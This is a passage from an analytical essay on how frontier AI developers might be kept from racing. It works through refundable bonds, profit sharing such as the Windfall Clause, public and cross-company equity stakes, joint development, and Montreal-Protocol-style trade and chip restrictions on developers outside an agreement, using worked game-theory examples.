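The threat that rivals will race in later rounds can keep a developer from racing now, but it stops working if everyone knows which round is the last. If a developer races in the last month of a twelve-month pause, its rival has no later month in which to retaliate. The rival expects this and sees no point in holding back in month 11, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to month 1.

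In *Refundable Deposits*, Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026) show that a deposit can give players a reason to cooperate when there are no future rounds to provide one. In each round, players may pay money to a neutral intermediary, who returns it at the end to those who have kept to the agreement. For a prisoner's dilemma, they find that the final refund must be at least as large as the gain from defecting in the last round, which is 15 in the running example. This minimum does not depend on the length of the agreement.

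If the developers have a monthly discount factor of 0.9, the threat of future racing is enough to deter a breach in every month except the last, so each developer needs just over 15 on deposit by the start of month 12. If deposits earn no interest, paying 15 in month 11 costs a developer only 1.5, because it gets the money back a month later. Paying it in month 1 costs about 10.3.

Late deposits are cheap but leave the earlier months without a bond. Salizzoni and colleagues favour earlier deposits for international agreements, where the main danger is that a country withdraws early. AI developers have a similar reason to pay at the start, since an early breach could give one of them a permanent lead.

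Deposits can also keep an agreement going after one member breaks it. In a public goods example from Salizzoni and colleagues, some of the remaining players keep cooperating because they would lose their own deposits if they stopped. The deposits have to be larger, because the player who cheated still benefits from the others' cooperation. For AI, this may be worth the larger deposits, since one developer racing against four restrained ones could be less dangerous than all five racing.

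### How large a bond would have to be

The two limits in the running example, 15 and 25, are about 25 and 42 per cent of what each developer gets from joint restraint. If a year of joint restraint were worth $100 billion to a company, it would need a bond of $25 billion to $42 billion.

No company has disclosed what it would gain by defecting, but companies' spending gives some idea of what they expect to win. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of compute in the eleven months to August 2026. A $1 billion bond would be about 0.2 per cent of that.

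*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models what drives developers to race. In the main example, three racing companies get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, while a common rule that served their joint interests would extend it to 69 months. Racing also makes a catastrophe more likely. Removing the contest for the commercial prize eliminates more than 90 per cent of that added risk if full-speed development has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and 69 per cent if the chance is 25 per cent.

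These figures partly reflect how Gan set up the model. The calculation removes the contest first and then the other cause, which is that each company bears only part of the danger it creates. If it doesn't always use that order, the figures fall to 65 and 44 per cent. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their compute on research. Still, if the commercial prize matters anywhere near this much, a bond has to be large enough to compete with it.

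Shorter pledges need smaller bonds. If the gain from defecting grows steadily, a one-month pledge needs only a twelfth of the bond that a one-year pledge does, and a developer can post the same money again the next month. This doesn't work if a single month of racing can secure a lasting lead.

### Cash, shares or compute

| Asset | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Cash or government debt | Keeps its value if the developer fails | Expensive to lock up in large amounts |
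| The developer's own shares | Cost more to lose if racing succeeds | Hard to value, and worth little if the developer fails |
| A guarantee from a bank or insurer | Leaves the developer's cash free | Deters little unless the guarantor can recover the money from the developer |
| Compute | Losing it slows the developer down | Loses value as chips age |

Suppose a developer that races alone must give its restrained rival a fixed share of everything it gains. The share must be above a fifth to make restraint the best reply to restraint, and above a third to make it dominant. Unlike a fixed sum of cash, this penalty grows with the prize, but it may still be too small. If racing alone were worth 150 instead of 75, the share would have to be above three fifths.

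A bond backed by an asset whose value depends on the developer's own success can become worthless when it is needed. Some American states let large coal companies guarantee the cost of restoring mined land without depositing anything. Several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with such guarantees outstanding.

No leading AI developer appears to have posted a forfeitable bond to guarantee its restraint. The closest proposals rely on hardware or software. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that would let owners lock their chips to a set of rules for a fixed period. The owner could not undo the lock, and the device could prove to others that the lock was in place. Two rival developers could each agree to lock their chips if the other did the same. They could also promise to renew the locks some time before expiry, so that each would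 have warning if the other did not renew.

Such a lock can prevent a breach, while a cash bond only punishes one. But a developer could still race on chips without the lock. An agreement could combine the two ideas by having the lock switch off some of a developer's chips as a penalty for a breach. This would be safer than handing the chips to a rival, which could use them to race.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically. Future AI agents that run AI companies could use them to promise not to build systems above a certain capability without enough safeguards, as long as others made the same promise. A person might get around some of these commitments by shutting the agent down. A smart contract could also hold a cash bond and pay it out automatically, but it would still rely on someone to report whether a developer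 had broken its pledge.

With AI catastrophe bonds, as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains, investors would put up the money instead of the developer and lose some or all of it if a defined catastrophe occurred. The developer would pay them a regular fee. Like an insurance premium, this fee would discourage racing only if it were higher for a developer that races.

Researchers have also not yet tested commitments in the AI race experiment described earlier. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* lists them among the most important future extensions.

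### Who holds the bond and who rules on a breach

The intermediary in Salizzoni and colleagues' model has to see what the players do, keep their money safe and follow a refund rule that it announced in advance. In the model, it can keep forfeited deposits. In practice this would give it a reason to find breaches, so it should earn the same fee whether deposits are returned or forfeited. Gerber and Wichardt suggest an independent institution such as the World Bank for this role.

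A bond can shift the burden of proof to the developer. A regulator normally has to prove a violation before it can fine a developer, but a developer that wants its deposit back can be required to show that it kept its promise. If it refused to let inspectors in, it would lose the bond even if nobody had found a secret training run. But even an honest developer can't prove that it has no hidden computers, so the agreement should specify which records and inspections are enough.

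A separate panel should decide whether there has been a breach, and it must do so quickly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. At the start of the pause, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret development to catch up. After two years it would need only 5.74 months, because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. A ruling that took six months would then come too late.

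Fast rulings are more likely to be wrong, which is a reason to split the decision. The panel could decide within weeks whether the other developers are free to stop restraining themselves. A slower process, with a right of appeal, could decide who gets the money. Appealing would not help a cheat much, because the holder would keep the cheat's bond in the meantime.

With a bond of 40 and a 5 per cent chance of a false finding in each round, an honest developer still loses 2 a round on average. If forfeited bonds go to the rival, gains and losses from false findings cancel out over time between similar developers, but each has a reason to accuse the other falsely. The agreement can discourage this by requiring the accuser to deposit 3, which it loses if the accusation fails. An accusation with a 5 per cent chance of success then costs the accuser 0.85 on average, while one with an 80 per cent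 chance is still well worth making.

The holder can return a bond in stages as the developer meets its obligations. US mining law lets regulators release up to 60 per cent of a coal company's bond once it has refilled and reshaped the land, and the rest after later stages of restoration. The holder of a bond for AI restraint could do the same, but the remaining amount would always have to exceed the developer's gain from defecting. In the running example, the holder could safely reduce a bond of 60 to 30 before the pledge ended, but not to 10.

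### Would courts enforce it?

Courts in the US and England may refuse to enforce a contract term that punishes a breach. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, agreed damages are enforceable if they are reasonable in light of the loss, and a bond is unenforceable to the extent that it exceeds the loss. English courts have been more flexible since a 2015 UK Supreme Court ruling, and ask whether the amount is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in having the contract kept. If a third party holds the money, a developer that breaks its promise has to sue to get it back, but it could still win.

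A forfeited bond is easier to defend if it goes to the party that restrained than if it is destroyed. If B races while A restrains, A gets 10 instead of 60, a loss of 50. If B's bond is between 25 and 50 and goes to A, it is large enough to make restraint dominant and no larger than A's loss. A destroyed bond compensates nobody, so it looks much more like a penalty.

This argument fails if inspectors catch fewer than half of all breaches, because the bond then has to exceed 50 to make restraint dominant. Developers would also need evidence for their estimate of the loss, and much of the harm from a breach might fall on people who never signed the agreement. A law that required bonds and set their size would avoid these problems and reduce the antitrust risk that Felstead sees in a private pact.

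### If winning matters more than the bond

A developer may expect to win so completely that it no longer cares about money, or that nobody can make it forfeit the bond. If racing alone brings a 50 per cent chance of such a victory, the expected loss from forfeiting the bond halves, so the two limits double from 15 and 25 to 30 and 50, even if the victory is worth nothing extra.

If the victory is worth another 200, the bond needed to make restraint a developer's best response to restraint by others is about 39 when the chance of victory is 10 per cent, and 230 when it is 50 per cent. Few developers could deposit several times what they expect to gain from joint restraint. Locks on chips would be more useful here, because they can stop a developer before it wins.

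Even a moderate bond may be too large for a poorer rival. Suppose A can deposit 40 but B can deposit only 10, and forfeited bonds go to the other developer. B still gets 65 by racing alone, more than the 60 from joint restraint. A can expect B to race, and would then get 20 by restraining and 35 by racing. A therefore races too, although its own bond would deter it if B kept its word.

B could safely post less than A if it had less to gain by defecting. Otherwise, an investor or a cloud computing company could deposit the remaining 30 on B's behalf. This would deter B only if B had to repay that backer after losing the bond, and a developer with few assets might be unable to.

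## Sharing the gains so that losing the race costs less

A bond deters racing only if the developer can afford a large deposit and somebody can prove a breach. Developers could avoid both problems by agreeing in advance to share what they earn, whoever wins. This would narrow the gap between what the winner and the losers earn, so each developer would have less reason to race, even if nobody ever learned who had raced.

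### What sharing does to the payoffs

Suppose each developer in the running example gives a share *s* of its payoff to the other. If both make the same choice, the transfers cancel out and each still gets 60 or 35. If only one races, it keeps part of its 75 and receives part of the other's 10, so racing alone is worth 75 − 65*s* and restraining alone is worth 10 + 65*s*.

Restraint is the best reply to restraint if racing alone is worth less than 60, which requires *s* to exceed 15/65, or about 23 per cent. It is also the best reply to racing if restraining alone is worth more than 35, which requires *s* to exceed 25/65, or about 38 per cent.

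| Share given to the other | Racing alone | Restraining alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75 | 10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 62 | 23 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 25% | 58.75 | 26.25 | Stag hunt, with a threshold of 87.5% |
| 30% | 55.5 | 29.5 | Stag hunt, with a threshold of 55% |
| 40% | 49 | 36 | Restraint is dominant |
| 50% | 42.5 | 42.5 | Restraint is dominant |

Sharing the gains weakens both the hope of winning and the fear of losing, as does a forfeited bond paid to the rival. But unlike the bond, sharing doesn't require a panel to find a breach first. Accountants only have to check profits.

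If two developers split their profits equally, each earns the most when their combined profit is largest. That total is 120 if both hold back, 85 if one races and 70 if both race. But if racing produced the largest combined profit, an equal split would give both a reason to race. Sharing makes developers care about each other's profits, but it doesn't make them care about harm to the public.

Larger groups have to share more. In the earlier example with five developers, each would have to give about 55 per cent of its payoff to the other four to make joint restraint an equilibrium, and 71 per cent to make restraint dominant. An equal split, in which each gives away 80 per cent, would be enough for both.

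### If the money goes to the public

Suppose instead that each developer gives half of its payoff to the public. Each then keeps 30 if both show restraint and 17.5 if both race. If only one races, it keeps 37.5 and the other keeps 5. Racing is still the better choice for each developer, whatever the other does. This remains true at a higher percentage, or at a rate that rises with profits, as long as a developer that earns more also keeps more. Giving to the public makes winning worth less, but the loser gets none of the winner's money.

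Such donations can still make other measures more effective. If half of each payoff goes to the public, the gain from defecting falls from 15 to 7.5 and the loss from restraining alone falls from 25 to 12.5, so a regulator would need only half the penalty.

Donations may also change the game if developers care about what the money does. If each developer donates half its payoff to good causes, those causes get 60 when both restrain and 42.5 when only one races. Joint restraint becomes an equilibrium if each developer values a donated unit at more than 43 per cent of a unit it keeps. For restraint to be dominant, a developer would have to value donations more than its own profits.

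### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, developed the best-known proposal of this kind. An AI company would sign a binding contract to donate part of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy. The main aims were to help people who lose their jobs to AI and to limit inequality. The obligations would rise in brackets, like an income tax, and these rates are only illustrative:

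| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this bracket to donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1–1% | 1% |
| 1–10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company with profits equal to 2 per cent of world output would give away about a tenth of them. Obligations would start at profits of about $120 billion a year, or 0.1 per cent of world output, which is now roughly $120 trillion. Anthropic would owe nothing even if it matched its revenue from the third quarter of 2026 in every quarter and all of that revenue were profit.

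O'Keefe and colleagues want signatories to always be better off when they earn more, so that they have no reason to hide profits or stop innovating. This also means the clause alone cannot make restraint the best choice for a developer that cares only about its own profits.

Directors of an American company must act in its interest, and shareholders could argue that such a large gift breaks this duty. O'Keefe and colleagues rely mainly on Delaware law, because many large American companies are incorporated there. Delaware courts allow reasonable corporate gifts and use the federal limit on tax deductions, 10 per cent of taxable income, as a guide. The clause could require more, but courts judge a decision by what directors could expect when they made it, and a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which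 seemed reasonable at the time and later brought him more than $5.3 billion.

*The Windfall Clause* gives the example of a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year under the clause, but the expected cost at signing, after discounting, is only $649 million. With a 20 per cent chance, the expected cost is about $13 billion. The argument that directors can legally sign therefore gets weaker as a windfall becomes more likely, and companies become less willing to sign. Public benefit corporations such as Anthropic have more legal freedom to give money away, because their directors must consider the public as well as shareholders.

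Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, tested the idea in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where enmity measures how much a team minds losing. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. The winner then donates a share *τ* of the prize. Let *w* measure how companies see the donation, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause multiplies enmity by:

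(1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τw*)

Lower enmity gives the leader less reason to cut safety. But if *w* is 1, the whole expression equals 1 and the clause has no effect on safety.

In their main example, two companies each have an enmity of 0.5, and the largest possible difference in capability is worth twice as much as dropping all precautions. If *w* is 0.4, their formulas give these results, where a safe win without a pledge is worth 1:

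| Share of the prize pledged | Risk of disaster | Average payoff to each company |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.578 |
| 50% | 15% | 0.575 |
| 80% | 7% | 0.585 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.600 |

A company therefore does slightly worse by pledging half the prize than by pledging nothing, but better by pledging all of it. If *w* is above about 0.42, even a full pledge leaves the companies worse off than no pledge. Bova and colleagues also find that companies will accept less attractive causes when the race is more dangerous, because the clause then prevents more disasters. These results depend on how much companies really care about the causes, which nobody has measured.

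### Public stakes in AI companies

In 2026 politicians and AI companies began to discuss giving the public a stake in the companies. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes in AI Companies* (2026) reported in June that President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were interested. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman then suggested that leading AI companies each give 5 per cent of their equity to US sovereign funds.

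Anthropic announced its own plan in October. The company will commit 5 per cent of its shares to a new fund if stockholders approve, according to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The board can add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent by which the company's value exceeds a set baseline. *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the companies justify such plans by citing the disruption AI could bring to jobs.

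None of this money would go to a rival that held back. If 5 per cent of every payoff in the running example went to the public, the gain from defecting would fall only from 15 to 14.25. Anthropic's fund would take a larger share as the company grew, but Anthropic owns the fund, and its board decides on each increase.

A government fund with shares in every leading developer could also affect the race, because it would gain from whatever raised the companies' combined value. In the running example, that is joint restraint. But if investors expected limits on AI to reduce that value, the government would have a financial reason not to impose them.

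### Equity swaps and common owners

Developers could share profits directly by giving each other stock. If A and B each own 30 per cent of the other, part of what A pays B comes back to A through its stake in B. The outside shareholders of each company receive about 77 per cent of its own payoff and 23 per cent of the other's. Stakes above 30 per cent therefore make joint restraint an equilibrium, assuming that managers act for those shareholders. Restraint is dominant only if the stakes exceed 62.5 per cent, and each company would then own most of the other.

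If A owns part of B and B owns none of A, the same limits apply, but only A's incentives change. Court filings in 2025 showed that Google owned 14 per cent of its competitor Anthropic. In the running example, Google would need more than twice that stake to hold back if Anthropic did.

An investor who owns shares in two competing companies benefits when they compete less. Researchers disagree about whether this affects how companies behave. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, estimated that common owners had raised American airline fares by 3 to 7 per cent. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the airline data and found no such effect. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) studied breakfast cereals and found that prices were more consistent with companies maximising their own profits than with companies serving common owners. All three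 studies concern prices, so they are only indirect evidence about how common ownership affects the speed at which companies develop new technology.

Some critics think AI companies' stakes in one another already weaken competition. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* argues that regulators should make companies unwind these stakes. Jing, writing for ProMarket, also sees a risk to competition, but mentions economists who describe the market for language models as fiercely competitive. Neither article measures the effect. Even if the stakes have slowed the race, the companies still complain about competitive pressure.

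### OpenAI's promise to step aside

A developer can also share success by joining the winner. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to assist a rival that was close to success, but only if the rival was a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project". OpenAI planned to work out the details case by case. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

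This promise could help a leader that races only because rivals are close behind. In the running example, suppose A would get 35 if it kept racing. Stepping aside would get it 60 if the leader then slowed down and 10 if the leader kept racing, so it is worthwhile only if the leader is more than 50 per cent likely to slow down. A guaranteed payment of 15 from the leader would lower that threshold to 20 per cent. The charter doesn't promise OpenAI anything in return for its help, so OpenAI could lose a lot by keeping the promise.

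The conditions are also hard to judge. OpenAI would decide whether a rival shared its values and was close to success, and it would have a reason to say no. When several companies are months apart, more than one might meet the conditions, including OpenAI itself. The promise could even encourage rivals to race to become the project OpenAI helps, although only a safety-conscious project would qualify.

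OpenAI's website still carried the charter in June 2026, but the promise to stop competing no longer seems to guide the company. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) points out that the principles OpenAI published in April do not mention stepping aside. In June, OpenAI (2026) said that those principles guide its work. Its November statement on superintelligence says that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", which fits poorly with the promise. Rivals should therefore give the promise little weight unless OpenAI renews it with clear conditions.

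### Developing AI together

Developers that build one system together have less reason to race each other. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that a US-led partnership of allied countries and companies acquire a world-leading computing cluster and train an advanced model on it. People could use the model over the internet, or licensed organisations in each country could receive a copy, adapt it and sell access. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several proposals for joint laboratories as a way to attract countries to a safety treaty.

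*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* gives some theoretical support for having fewer separate projects. In its model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. If there are too many companies, they race even though they expect to be worse off if one of them succeeds. Merging companies can help under some conditions. But giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner in the model, and can raise or lower the risk depending on the number of companies. Pooling computing power could therefore do harm if the partners use it mainly to go faster.

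Members of a joint project would also be tempted to run secret projects of their own. A member that learned from the joint work and then raced alone might do better than a developer that never joined, so the partners would still need inspections. An agreement that pooled other research as well as safety work would face closer antitrust scrutiny.

### Access for developers that hold back

A leader could offer its rivals access to its technology instead of money. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) models a bargain in which a trailing country gives up one dangerous kind of technology in return for some of the leader's other discoveries. The paper compares this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and receive help with civilian nuclear power.

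A leader's promise to pay its rival to stay out of the race can fail because the leader no longer needs to pay once it is far enough ahead. The rival expects this and refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at the start, the rival can take the money and keep racing. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the rival close enough to start racing again if the leader stops sharing, so the leader has a reason to keep its word.

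When winning is worth a great deal, the bargain works only if the gap between the countries is neither too small nor too large. It can work even if they cannot monitor each other perfectly. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have, although alliances also helped persuade countries not to build them. Some critics think civilian assistance helped weapons spread. This problem could be worse for AI, because a country can use the same model for both medicine and cyberattacks.

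In the running example, a bargain like this leaves both developers better off than if both race, provided that access is worth more than 25 to the developer that holds back and granting it reduces the leader's payoff by less than 40. Access to a finished model could meet both conditions, since serving one more customer is cheap. The leader would still be racing, but no rival would be forcing it to hurry.

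Governments could also offer access to every developer that keeps to a limit. If access is worth 20, joint restraint is worth 80 and restraining alone is worth 30, which produces a stag hunt with a threshold of 50 per cent, as a penalty of 20 for racing would. If access is worth more than 25, restraint becomes dominant. But computing power is a risky reward unless the provider can prevent developers from using it to train more capable models.

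Countries that do not lead in AI may want access to it more than limits on its development. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, consider sharing AI resources, access to AI systems, and the profits from those systems. *International Agreements on AI Safety* suggests that such offers could encourage these countries to join a treaty and help leading countries win a larger share of the world market. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, point out that rivalry between the US and China strongly influences who gets these benefits. A country that depends on its rival's models may fear losing access in a dispute.

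### If the winner refuses to pay

Developers agree to share before they know who will win, but the winner would rather keep everything. With a share of 40 per cent in the running example, the winner owes the loser 26 more than it receives, so it will pay only if it would lose more than that by refusing. If each developer thinks the winner is only 50 per cent likely to pay, the agreement affects their choices as a guaranteed share of 20 per cent would, and they are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

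In Bova and colleagues' model, a leader usually still prefers the Windfall Clause to no clause after it learns how far ahead it is, because the clause makes the race safer. For example, if *w* is 0.4, a leader that would otherwise accept a 40 per cent risk of disaster does best to pledge about 53 per cent of the prize, which raises its payoff from 0.6 to 0.79. But this gives the leader a reason to stay in the agreement only until it wins, because paying after that no longer makes the race safer.

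OpenAI once limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and promised the rest to its non-profit parent. It dropped the limit when it restructured in 2025, before it had earned enough profit to reach it, and instead gave the non-profit a valuable stake of about a quarter of the company's shares.

Developers could make it harder for the winner to keep all the gains by exchanging shares at the start. The winner would then have to take away something its rival already owned. The contract would also have to stop the winner from issuing many new shares to itself or moving profits to another company. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest covering all of a signatory's subsidiaries and giving those who distribute the money access to any AI that would help the company in court. None of this would be enough if the winner became too powerful for courts to control.

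### Safety work and competition

A developer that gives away half its profits also gives away half of what it earns from being safe. Suppose it could spend 3 on testing to avoid a loss of 5. If it pays the whole cost but shares the benefit equally with another developer, it would spend 3 to gain 2.5, so it skips the tests. If the two developers share the cost as well, the tests raise their combined profits by 2, and each gets 1. Cost sharing works for spending that accountants can measure, but not for managers' attention or for patience.

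Sharing can also pay for safety research that benefits everyone. If the research costs 6 units and is worth 4 to each of two developers, A and B, then A loses 2 by funding it alone. If they split the costs and benefits equally, each gains 1.

The danger to customers is harder to avoid. Developers that split all their profits have little reason to cut prices or improve their products to win business from each other, so customers would be worse off even if competition law allowed the arrangement. Developers could instead agree to share only very large profits. If the two developers split equally only the part of each payoff above 35, racing alone is worth 55 and restraining alone is worth 30. This makes the game a stag hunt with a threshold of 50 per cent, and the developers still compete for ordinary profits. The same limit would weaken another objection to the Windfall Clause, that investors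 would prefer companies that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest donating shares instead of cash, so that a signatory could still offer new investors a prior claim on profits.

### Power and prestige

Some of what developers hope to win is not money. The first company to build a much more capable AI might gain political influence and lasting fame, and a country might gain military power. If such gains make up 30 of the 75 from racing alone and the winner cannot share them, the two limits rise from 23 and 38 per cent to 43 and 71 per cent. If they make up more than 35 of the 75, even an equal split of the money cannot make joint restraint an equilibrium.

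Bova and colleagues assume that the winner can divide the whole prize. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their clause shares profits but not control, and they want any donated shares to carry no votes. Developers that fear a rival's power would need a say in how the winner used its system, for example through board seats or a veto over certain uses. They could also ask for a copy of the system, which would divide power more evenly but give more people the means to misuse it.

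## Dealing with developers outside the agreement

Developers that agree to hold back or to share their gains still have to worry about those that haven't. An agreement can fail even if every member keeps it, because the members' restraint makes racing more rewarding for nonmembers.

### What staying out is worth

In the earlier example with five developers, the payoff from racing rises from 35 to 75 if the other four restrain themselves. In practice, a developer outside the agreement could win customers who want the most capable model, hire researchers who dislike the limits, and attract investors looking for faster growth.

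Some developers outside the agreement are easier to influence than others. Open-weight developers are a special case because once they publish a model's weights, anyone can run or modify it.

| Outsider | What it gains from others' restraint | What can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| New company in a member country | Customers, staff and investors | A law that covers every developer |
| Open-weight developer | Time to catch up, and users who want fewer restrictions | Limits on training, since nobody can recall a published model |
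| Company in a non-member country | All of these, and perhaps its government's support | Trade restrictions, or an agreement with its government |

Outsiders can also weaken the agreement itself. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, points out that members could secretly move research to a country that has not joined. Even a harmless outsider costs money to monitor, and few countries share that cost when the agreement is new. Companies in countries that are thinking of joining may lobby against joining, fearing that less careful foreign rivals will undercut them.

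### Why large agreements fall apart

The economist Scott Barrett, whose threshold experiments the second section described, has spent much of his career on this problem. No world government can force countries to sign an environmental treaty or stay in it, so in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett looked for treaties that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

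Suppose each of 100 countries can cut its pollution at a cost of 10, and each cut is worth 3 to every country, including the one that makes it. If four countries agree to cut, each pays 10 and gets 12. If one of them leaves, the other three would each pay 10 to get 9, so they stop cutting too, and the country that left loses its net gain of 2. A fifth country has no reason to join, since it would pay 10 for an extra 3. The self-enforcing agreement therefore has four members, although every country would gain 290 if all 100 made the cut.

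| Value of one cut to each country | Gain per country if all 100 cut | Members of the self-enforcing agreement | Average gain per country under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 290 | 4 | 11.6 |
| 0.45 | 35 | 23 | 8.1 |
| 0.15 | 5 | 67 | 3.4 |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show Barrett's main result: a self-enforcing treaty can attract many members only when there is little to gain from cooperation. When each cut is very valuable, a handful of countries will keep making cuts whatever the others do, so everyone else can safely stay out.

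Like the four-signature pledge, an agreement among four of the five developers is stable because it collapses if any member leaves. If all five join, the agreement is unstable because any member can gain 15 by leaving while the other four keep to it.

AI may be a harder case than pollution. A climate treaty keeps most of its benefit if one small country stays out. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett also discusses problems in which the result depends on whoever does least. Smallpox, for example, could have spread again from the last country that had it. Dangerous AI is similar if a single developer can cause a disaster. But no country gained by keeping smallpox, so the others had only to help the last one get rid of it, whereas the last AI developer to keep racing may have more to gain than anyone.

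### How the Montreal Protocol made joining pay

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then used in refrigerators and spray cans. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it. Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the protocol's designers succeeded because they changed what countries gained by staying out.

Members of the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside it, and later stopped exporting CFCs to those countries and buying products containing CFCs from them. An outsider could still make refrigerators with CFCs, but it could sell them only to other outsiders, and that market shrank as more countries joined.

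Suppose the five AI developers belong to a similar agreement. Each member's trade restrictions lower an outsider's payoff by 8, and every member loses 1 in trade for each outsider. The payoffs are otherwise the same as in the earlier example.

| Other developers already in | Payoff from staying out | Payoff from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 6 |
| 1 | 37 | 19.5 |
| 2 | 39 | 33 |
| 3 | 41 | 46.5 |
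| 4 | 43 | 60 |

A developer does better by staying out when few others have joined. Once three have joined, the fourth gains by joining, and then so does the fifth. The restrictions have created this tipping point, so the remaining problem is getting the first three to join.

A participation threshold solves that problem, as it does in an assurance contract. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries had ratified it, together accounting for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals in 1986. With a threshold of four in the AI example, the developer that stays out gets only 43, instead of the 75 it would get without trade restrictions, so it signs too.

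Payments won over countries that had less to gain. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members created a fund to pay the additional costs of replacing the chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In the AI example, suppose joint restraint is worth only 40 to the fifth developer. It would stay out and get 43. The other four each gain 13.5 if it joins, so they could give it 1 each, raising its payoff to 44, and still be 12.5 better off. Trade restrictions make the necessary payment much smaller. Without them, the fifth developer would get 75 by staying out and would want at least 35 to join, and each of the others could threaten to leave unless it was paid as well.

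The threat also has to be credible, since trade restrictions hurt the countries that impose them. Members of the Montreal Protocol had their own reason to carry out the threat. Without the restrictions, companies could have moved their factories to countries outside the protocol and sold the same products back to members.

Not all of this success carries over to AI. The US government estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits worth more than $1 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer, even if no other country did the same. Cutting them was therefore close to a dominant strategy for the US, the largest user. Few companies made CFCs, and some of them expected to sell the substitutes, whereas AI developers that slow down have no substitute to sell.

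The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions from industrialised countries, had a participation threshold but no trade restrictions. The US never ratified it and suffered no penalty. The threshold was low enough for the protocol to take effect without the US, and nothing in it then gave the US a reason to join. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent, but it could avoid this by leaving or by refusing a new target. Canada withdrew in 2011, when its emissions were far above its target.

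### Climate clubs

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus estimated how large trade penalties would have to be to get countries to join a climate agreement. He modelled 15 regions that could join a club by adopting a minimum carbon price. Members charged the same tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how polluting the goods were to produce. Nordhaus tried carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs of up to 10 per cent.

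Without a tariff, no club survived. At a carbon price of $25, nearly every region joined when tariffs were a few per cent. At $100, few joined even with a 10 per cent tariff. A trade penalty that enforces a mild limit may therefore be far too small for a strict one. AI developers or governments could start with a limit that burdens members little, such as a short wait before release, and tighten it as the club grows and exclusion does more harm to outsiders.

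Nordhaus's tariffs also raise money for the countries that impose them, so members want to use them. But refusing to sell chips to an outsider costs the seller revenue. His main results also leave out retaliation, which would matter a great deal if the outsider were China.

### Chips, cloud access and markets

Members of an AI agreement could deny outside developers chips, remote use of data centres, or access to the members' customers. Chips would give members the most leverage. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, American companies design the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print the most advanced circuits. Three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the memory. A coalition that included these countries and China could prevent almost anyone else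 from making modern AI chips, and the chips outsiders already owned would wear out or become obsolete.

The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions only made it less profitable to keep using CFCs. Withholding chips from an outsider also slows it down, which protects members that hold back. Suppose an outsider is six months behind the members, measured at everyone's earlier pace.

| Members' speed | Months until an outsider at full speed catches up | Months if chip restrictions slow it to 70% |
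|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 8.6 |
| 50% | 12 | 30 |
| 70% | 20 | Never |

Chip restrictions help much more when members slow down than when they stop. The restrictions add 18 months to the time before the outsider catches up if members work at half speed, but less than three months if members halt completely. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that an outsider's speed doesn't depend on the members. If the outsider mostly copies the members' published methods or trains on their models' outputs, it will slow down as it gets close, and the members will have more time.

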